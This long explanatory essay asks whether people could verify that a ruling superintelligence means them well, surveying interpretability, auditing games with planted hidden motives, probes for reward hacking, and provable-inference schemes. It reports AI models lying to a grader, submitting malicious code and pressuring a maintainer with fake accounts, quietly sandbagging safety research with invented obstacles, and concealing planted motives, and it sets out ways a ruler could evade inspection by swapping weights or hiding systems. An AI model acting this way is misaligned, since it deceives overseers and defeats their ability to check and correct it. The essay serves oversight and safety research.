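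As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four functions. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

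Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the explanations they have let them predict and control the system. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If people want a single explanation, the researchers recommend stricter standards, such as requiring it to cover every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. They acknowledge that they studied toy networks very unlike large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

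Some disagreements between rival accounts matter more to the inspectors than others. Two accounts could differ on every step of how the ruler adds up the cost of a hospital without affecting anyone's future. A disagreement over whether it would keep the hospital open once it no longer needed workers would matter much more. The XOR network has only four possible pairs of inputs, so explanations that fit all four cannot disagree about its answers. But a ruler will meet situations that no inspector has tried, and accounts that agree on all the tested ones may disagree there. The inspectors can settle any particular disagreement by running a copy of the ruler in the situation where the accounts differ, but only if they have thought of that situation.

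### Is there a general procedure?

A method that didn't depend on thinking of the right situation would be better, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 appears to rule this out. It concerns the function that a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that the program gives for each input. A property of such functions is non-trivial if at least one computable function has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always correctly decide whether the function that the program computes has that property.

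No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever order the closure of the hospitals. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and orders the closure if P finishes, then check whether the new program ever gives the order. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for all programs, whether they finish. Chalmers mentions Turing's result as a possible limit on reading a system's beliefs and desires, since these might sometimes depend on whether a computation ever ends.

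Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people under a ruling superintelligence want to know about only one. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never close a hospital, and proofs about much more complicated programs are possible too. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as it is right whenever it answers yes or no. Nor does it prevent engineers from writing a program and its proof together and rejecting any design they can't prove safe. But these options would help little if the ruler came from ordinary training, because today's neural networks come without such proofs and nobody could order a redesign after the handover.

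Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A ruler running on real computers has a finite number of possible states, and a network that performs a fixed number of steps for each answer always finishes. In principle, people could try every input, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 fragments each, which is far too many to try.

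The theorem also doesn't apply to telling a Steward from a Keeper that would never stop treating people well. If the two give the same output for every input, they compute the same function, so no property of that function can distinguish them. People would have to examine how each one computes it.

### Telling mechanisms apart at a reasonable cost

People therefore need a method that would finish in a useful amount of time. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), AI safety researcher and ARC founder Paul Christiano considers whether such a method must exist. He illustrates the problem with a test for prime numbers.

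The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by raising a smaller number a to the power n and dividing the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For n = 15 and a = 2, the power is 32,768 and the remainder is 8, so 15 isn't prime. The prime 563 passes the test for every a, but so does 561, even though it is 3 × 11 × 17.

Fermat showed that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the prime factors of 561, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So if a shares no factor with 561, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a, as it would if 561 were prime. The other values of a pass too. The number 563 passes because it is prime, while 561 passes because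 p − 1 divides 560 for each of its prime factors p.

Christiano worries that an AI's predictions could work like the Fermat test. Suppose a system chooses actions that it predicts will make cameras show smiling people. An action could do this by making people happy or by tampering with the cameras. Both would pass the system's test, and the system might be unable to distinguish them. Similarly, a ruling system might open hospitals because it predicts good health reports, even though false reports would meet its goal equally well. Christiano argues that if no efficient method can distinguish the two mechanisms, people can't detect the tampering however well they understand the model in other respects.

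Better tests for primes exist, and one of them, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that 561 isn't prime with a few extra steps. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, which is consistent with 561 being prime. But 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves a remainder of 67. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1. Since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is another, so 561 can't be prime.

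This suggests that people might always be able to find a better test if they looked hard enough. Christiano hopes so, and he knows of no clearly distinct mechanisms that efficient methods can't tell apart. But he gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim would have to hold for every kind of mechanism, and nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for a search for counterexamples to tell us much. Mathematicians also knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient ways to catch numbers like 561. Training might similarly produce a system with the equivalent of the Fermat test when nobody, including the system, has a better one.

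His low estimate is for a guarantee that covers all cases, and the inspectors of one ruler could manage with less. The ruler's own computations might also help them. A Keeper that intends to stop looking after people when its project no longer needs them must be able to recognize when that happens, so some process in its internals must detect the change quickly enough for the Keeper to act on it. ARC considers a related hope, that a system can tamper with well-protected sensors only by trying to, and that the attempt would be detectable.

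Even if such a process exists, people might not be able to find it. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, certain behaviors can be planted in a model so that nobody could feasibly discover them, even with full access to it. But if a Keeper recognizes when to change its conduct, inspectors at least have something to look for.

A ruler that cares only about good health reports might not represent the difference between a healthy population and records that describe one. As long as curing patients is the easiest way to get good reports, it cures them and has no need for the distinction. Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, usually assume that the knowledge is there, but this ruler would have no secret to report. It could start falsifying the records in its second century, when that became easier than curing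 patients, without ever having planned to.

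## What have interpretability tools found in today's models?

Researchers can sometimes find a hidden goal with existing tools, though no proof guarantees that people can. To measure how often the tools work, researchers run auditing games. One group trains a language model to have a secret flaw, and auditors, either people or AI systems, try to find it without being told what it is. The first group knows the flaw, so it can check the auditors' answers.

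### A planted motive

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They exploited a weakness in how companies train language models. For part of the training, a program called a reward model scores each answer in place of human judges, and the language model learns to give answers that score highly. Reward models miss some flaws in answers, so a language model can also learn to give answers that score highly but don't serve the user.

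In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later audited the same model and described how its makers had planted the motive. The makers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, on invented documents about a nonexistent scientific paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

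The resulting model is a little like a Keeper. It adds chocolate to a recipe to get a higher score, while an honest cook might add it because the diner would enjoy it, and someone who sees only the recipe can't tell the difference. Auditors had to find both the model's habits and the motive behind them to win the game.

Three of the four teams of researchers had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the motive. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and did not find it. This result doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, because the three successful teams also had the training data, which contained the documents about the fictional paper.

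AI agents later replayed the game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic's researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

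One of the agents' tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of features and represents any activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. For example, one moment in a recipe might be 0.8 of "dessert" plus 0.5 of "chocolate". Earlier agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one whose data left out the fictional paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the tool may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. People under a ruling superintelligence might have no such documents to find, because the records could be gone or the Keeper might have arrived at its construction project without ever reading about such a project.

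### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in English and works without the incriminating documents. It consists of two models that start as copies of the target, the model under study. Training repeats four steps.

1. The researchers run the target on some text and record its activation at one word, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

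2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description of the activation, typically a few short paragraphs.

3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it.

4. A training algorithm compares the rebuilt activation with the original. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

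If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, the error is the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers convert this into the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always output the average activation, h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose the average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5 and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions missed between 20% and 40% of the variation. Most of what they missed may be trivial, but the score doesn't measure that.

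The training also doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a code that only they understood, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers began by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which taught the verbalizer to write plain English. They also tested the finished system for a code by paraphrasing its descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

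An experiment with a rhyming couplet provides evidence that the target model, Claude Opus 4.6, uses what the descriptions mention. The descriptions refer to a rabbit at the end of the first line, "grab it", before the model has begun the second. The researchers rewrote a description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy.

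Inspectors who ran the hospital test on a copy of the ruler could use such descriptions to choose which belief to change, starting with any that mentioned a need for workers. They could then change that belief by rewriting its description.

### What the models left unsaid

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the method to investigate a case of cheating during training. The model had to complete a programming task without a shortcut called a macro. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention deceiving anyone, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the false line as a way to mislead it.

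The descriptions also suggest that models recognize tests more often than their written output shows. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the test checks whether Claude resorts to blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

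Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives figures for other tests. In one, the model had opportunities to do damage while writing code. The descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test in 16% of runs, though it never said so. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

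Nobody can check directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. They rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and they pushed the model's activations toward or away from a pattern associated with testing. The descriptions generally changed as expected, which is good evidence that they track something real but doesn't show that a figure of 26% is accurate. The researchers read descriptions at only 50 points in each response and counted a single mention of testing as suspicion. In the blackmail test, this method found less suspicion than the model expressed openly, and even descriptions of words right next to an open remark about testing could fail to mention it.

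The same method might expose the Keeper with the construction project. If the Keeper checks whether it still needs human labor every time it approves a hospital budget, the descriptions might mention the check many years before it stops needing that labor.

### How much would a clean result be worth?

Anthropic also tried the new tool, natural language autoencoders, in the auditing game. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor using the tool found the planted motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the tool's descriptions and found one that labelled the habit as a known bias of reward models.

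This is an advance, because the auditors read the motive from the model rather than from the documents that had put it there. But they failed in at least 85% of attempts. Suppose people think their ruler is equally likely to be a Steward or a Keeper, and that an audit would expose a Keeper 15% of the time and never wrongly flag a Steward. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a Steward rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85), or about 54%. With the pooled agents' 42% success rate, it would rise to about 63%. An audit that did find something would be far more informative.

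Repeating the audit would help if each attempt failed for unrelated reasons. Ten independent audits, each with a 15% chance of success, would all miss a Keeper only about 20% of the time. But attempts can all fail for the same reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the output of an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the biases of reward models. The output of one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, such as one involving chocolate, but not those biases. They chose the earlier layer because previous research on the same model had found the relevant feature there. Auditors of an unfamiliar system wouldn't have that hint, and could keep running the tool on the wrong layer.

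The descriptions also include invented details. Those for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring words were more likely to be true. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

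A reader can catch an invented jacket by checking the original text, but there would be no text to check for a description of the ruler as valuing patients mainly as future workers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other methods. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, so the descriptions from a verbalizer made from a copy of it might never include that information.

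The verbalizer produces about 500 word fragments for every activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every step of a transcript longer than about ten thousand fragments. People inspecting a superintelligence that had ruled for a century would have to choose a tiny sample of its decisions.

### Cheaper ways to read a model

Other tools are faster but don't produce full sentences. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a fixed rule for translating an activation in a given layer into words.

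Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions contribute tables so noisy that they distort the average. Suppose that at three positions, one number in the activation affects the score of the word "cheating" with strengths of 2, 3 and 4. The average is 3, so a high value counts as a sign that the model was thinking of cheating. A fourth, noisy position with a strength of −21 would bring the average to −3, and the same value would then count as a sign that it wasn't. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, makes a separate table for each group and learns to discard most of the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But a list of words still has the weakness that Chalmers pointed out, since "hospital" and "labor" could both appear whether the ruler was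 using its patients or protecting them from overwork.

Probes are simpler still, because each detects only one thing. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability startup Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without doing what people wanted. The researchers collected simple examples of code with and without such cheating. They then averaged the model's activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with cheating.

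In a made-up case with two numbers per activation, the average is (3, 1) for cheating and (1, 1) for honest work, so the difference is (2, 0). A probe scores each activation by multiplying it by the difference, number by number, and adding the results. The cheating average scores 6 and the honest average scores 2. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, closer to cheating, so a probe with its threshold at 4 would raise an alarm. The calculation is so small that a company could run it continuously.

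Goodfire checked what the direction represented by finding the ordinary internet text that activated it most. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by using a faint signal to hide the information it would need to turn the maps back into photographs. Neither passage resembles the original code examples, which suggests the direction represents something like the general idea of gaming a measure.

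The researchers tested three open models on three sets of tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and tasks. They counted some fairly mild conduct, such as reciting a memorized solution when told to work one out. Their probes caught cases that another model missed when it read the written reasoning, and also worked on kinds of data the probes hadn't been trained on. A separate workshop paper, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, similarly found that activations reliably distinguish models that reward-hack from benign ones, often early in their reasoning.

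Reward hacking suits this method because it is so common. False alarms become a bigger problem when the conduct is rare. Suppose a ruler makes a million decisions a day, 100 of which serve a hidden purpose, and a probe catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The probe would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Inspectors would also need examples to build the probe, and nobody has examples of a superintelligence abandoning its subjects.

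### Investigating a model after the fact

In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October.

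In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites this assessment as an example of the forensic work that Anthropic's interpretability team now does. Such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it, which are not easy to determine from a record of its actions.

The institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), shows why finding out what a model knows isn't enough. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said attacking would be harmful. An inspector who found the concept of harm in its activations could easily have been reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said they were in a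 test, so their restraint could come from better values, suspicion of a test, or both.

Investigators can also have nearly every advantage and still not find the cause of a model's behavior. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff saw it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

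OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A comparison of the model's behavior under two descriptions of the same work exposed the problem. The company established that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, and that it accompanied ethical doubts in the model. But OpenAI didn't find the gap's exact cause, even though it owned and had trained the model. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them.

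### When outside evidence does better

Behavioral methods also did better in a larger experiment. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. Before that training, models that had learned their behavior from invented documents admitted it when asked about half the time. Afterwards, the most thoroughly trained ones admitted it about 2% of the time. An AI auditor then investigated each model with different tools and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

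The auditor succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. These were black-box tools, in which another model wrote a wide variety of prompts and collected the answers. One hidden behavior was praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The auditor exposed it by having the audited model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. When the auditor sent those users' messages back to the model, it praised their work.

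White-box tools helped in some cases. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the auditor never succeeded through conversation, but succeeded 88% of the time when using a model trained to answer questions about activations. In other cases, such tools produced accurate evidence that the auditor ignored, misread or failed to turn into the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues completed this work two months before Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, so it doesn't show how well those would have worked.

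What an audit can find depends heavily on whether the model hides its aims. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual checks on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three and didn't accuse either of two harmless models. This is encouraging about catching crude saboteurs, but a Keeper would be subtle.

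Black-box tools would help a ruler's subjects less than they have helped auditors, who could put a model in thousands of situations until one triggered the hidden behavior. People who can only watch the ruler govern can't do that. They would need a copy of it to experiment on, and with a copy they could use interpretability tools too.

### How far do researchers trust these tools?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that it is much harder to show that a model isn't deceptive than to find signs that it is. A single clear example can establish deception, but to rule it out, researchers would have to know they hadn't missed anything important, and their tools always leave part of a model unexplained. He still values interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

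In December of that year, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and judges its progress by experiments on those problems. It also acknowledged that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length, which would include any ruling superintelligence.

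Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on a long-term program to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misconduct that models don't mention in their reasoning. The need for this work has become more urgent, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps, so their written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey doesn't say that full understanding is impossible.

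Others have become more hopeful about the original program. Researchers had long believed that many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. On this view, researchers have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they can study the network.

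Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped find some of these examples, now thinks he and his colleagues misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report from *MIT Technology Review*, he thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons usually branch out from one concept into related ones. He describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

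A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata considers the two directions separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these directions have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

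Later studies give him some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Independently of Goodfire, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely in questions on two unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

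*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but help an auditor find hidden behaviors. The paper also uses neurons to study models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods it tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. People hope inspection will reveal this kind of concealment, because in ordinary use a model that hides what it knows can look just like one that doesn't know it.

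Critics are unconvinced that legible neurons make the larger problem much easier. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The 90% and 0.01% figures need not conflict, because someone could know what 90% of a government's employees do and have almost no idea why the government went to war. If Cammarata is right, inspectors would have a good list of the ruler's parts. They would still have to work out how those parts combine when it makes a decision, such as to build a hospital, and an intention to deceive might exist only in the combination.

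Even the list would have gaps. In a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million directions, 2% to 4% is 40,000 to 80,000 directions that nobody understands. These gaps hardly matter to someone looking for signs of cheating, who can start with the other directions, but as Nanda argues, they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that the ruler has no hidden goal.

### What a ruler's subjects might lack

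In all the successful audits, the auditors could use the model. They could ask it a question a thousand times, record its activations and run altered versions of it. Investigators sometimes lack this access even now, when people are still in charge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, but they couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internals. People ruled by a superintelligence could likewise have a long record of what it did but no access to the system itself.

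The researchers also controlled their tools. Anthropic trained its own verbalizers and could discard any that wrote nonsense, and Goodfire chose the examples that defined cheating for its probes. None of the models they studied had authority over the laboratory, but a ruling superintelligence might run the computers on which people built and tested their tools, and could tamper with the computers or the tools.

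In the auditing games, someone also knew that the models had hidden motives, so Anthropic can say that its auditors failed at least 85% of the time. If no one had known, the auditors might have mistaken many of those failures for evidence that the models had no hidden motives. People ruled by a superintelligence could practice on small models with planted goals and work out a success rate, but they couldn't check whether that rate held for a superintelligence, because they would have none with a known goal to test.

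## Could the ruler control what is inspected, or the instruments?

When Anthropic's auditors searched a model for its planted motive, they knew they had the right weights because their colleagues had made the model. People who inspect a ruling superintelligence may have only its word that the weights they receive are its own. A Keeper could give them the weights of a different system, one that does care about people, and continue to govern with its own.

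Customers of AI companies already face a milder version of this problem. They can't check which model answers their questions (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the reply. Outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

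People can sometimes detect a substitution from the output. *FARE* (Juarez, 2026) considers a company that gets one image generator certified and then quietly switches to a cheaper one. The paper's detector learns the traces that the certified generator leaves in its pictures, and can then assess from a single picture whether that generator could have made it. But the Steward and the Keeper could issue identical decrees, so people would need a way to link a decree to the particular set of weights that produced it.

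### Tying a decree to its weights

In Anthropic's proposal, the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint computed from all the model's weights. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two sets of weights with the same fingerprint. With each reply, the provider can then include a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. Anyone with the fingerprint can check the proof without seeing the weights.

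It may seem odd that someone could check an enormous calculation without redoing it. A small example shows one of the main ideas. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and 3, and the provider runs it on three pairs of inputs: (1, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 1). The provider reports totals of 5, 4 and 11. The checker picks three random multipliers, say 3, 1 and 2, and uses them to blend the inputs into a single pair:

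3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (4, 1) = (13, 5)

The neuron should get 2 × 13 + 3 × 5 = 41 from this pair. Blending the reported totals in the same way gives 3 × 5 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 11, which is also 41, so the report passes. If the provider had reported 12 instead of 11, the blend would have been 43.

This saves the checker no work for a single neuron, but the checker can reuse the same blended inputs for every neuron in a layer. For a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, applied to 1,000 words, the checker does about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

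The provider has to commit to its numbers before it knows the multipliers. Otherwise it could report 7, 4 and 8, which also blend to 41 although two of them are wrong. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, the provider fixes the weights by publishing a commitment before any of the challenges that test them.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally, but anyone can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

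The prototype is far from being able to cover a government. The Chinese technology site 智东西 describes its limits in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The prototype handles at most 1,024 word fragments at a time. It also works on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and the ordinary version can give a different answer. In one case, the ordinary version gave a boiling time of 7 minutes and the whole-number version gave 8, so a mismatch isn't always a sign of tampering. The proof also comes after the reply, so a user may already have acted on a false reply.

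People under a ruler could use a more developed version of the system. They would obtain the weights, compute the fingerprint themselves, and inspect the weights. They would then ask for proofs that the same weights had produced a random 1% of the ruler's decrees, chosen after the ruler had issued them. At FlashProve's rates, this would less than double the ruler's computing. If a Keeper had used other weights for 300 decrees, the sample would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The Keeper would then have to refuse to supply a proof, which might make people suspicious.

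### What a valid proof leaves open

A ruler that cryptographically committed to its own weights could prove that every decree it issued came from those weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that such proofs check whether an output matches the committed weights, but not how anyone obtained them.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes broader proofs, which can show that a developer carried out each step of training on particular data, or that a finished model reaches a certain score on inputs an auditor chooses. The score is still evidence from outputs alone. A complete proof of training would rule out secret changes to the data, but people could know exactly how a model was trained and still not know what it wants. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra itself but couldn't find the exact cause of the model's poor work on safety research.

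The ruler could also run other systems at the same time. 智东西 discusses the same problem with rules that would let companies use certain chips to run models but not to train stronger ones. A company could prove that it had run its approved model all week without proving that it had trained nothing else. Similarly, a ruler could govern with the committed weights while an uninspected system ran the construction project.

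A hidden system could even make the decisions itself. Suppose the committed model, the Steward, relies on briefings about the country. The hidden system, the Keeper, writes in a briefing that a hospital is empty, and the Steward orders it closed. The proof is valid because the inspected weights did produce that order from that briefing, but the Keeper in effect decided to close the hospital. People would have to trace the source of the inputs as well as the outputs.

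The software around a model can also affect the answers people get. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organization Forethought, gives an example. Anthropic disclosed in its technical description of its model Claude Fable that the system would silently give worse answers if a separate classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier language models. An inspector who had read only Fable's weights would not have known about this.

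If people could account for every computer, they could rule out hidden systems. For example, if they knew that the ruler had 1,000 chips, and they had proofs covering all the work those chips did, no chip would be free for anything else. Before the handover, officials could try to count chips by visiting factories and data centers. Afterwards, the ruler would run the factories, and some of its computers might be at a construction site in space.

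All these proofs are also reliable only if the ruler can't forge them. FlashProve is designed for 128-bit security, so an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or more than 3 × 10³⁸. But that depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions, and if there is a shortcut, a superintelligence would be well placed to find it.

### Goals that change after the inspection

Even if people read the right weights and correctly conclude that they have a Steward, the result describes the ruler only as it was on the day they inspected it. The ruler might later alter its own weights or build a successor and put it in charge.

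New weights have a new fingerprint, so people who kept asking for proofs would at least find out that something had changed. They could then inspect the new version, though a ruler that kept learning might produce one every day. Even rare failures to pass on its goals would add up. If the ruler replaces itself once a year, and each new version has a 99.5% chance of keeping its predecessor's concern for people, that concern has a 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of surviving a hundred replacements. The chance may be higher, because a Steward would want its successors to care about people and would probably be better than people at making sure they did. A Keeper would be just as careful to pass on its construction project.

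A ruler can also change its mind without changing its weights. It might reason its way to a new conclusion, write it down and read its notes before the next decision. The fingerprint of its weights would stay the same, so people would have to inspect the notes as well.

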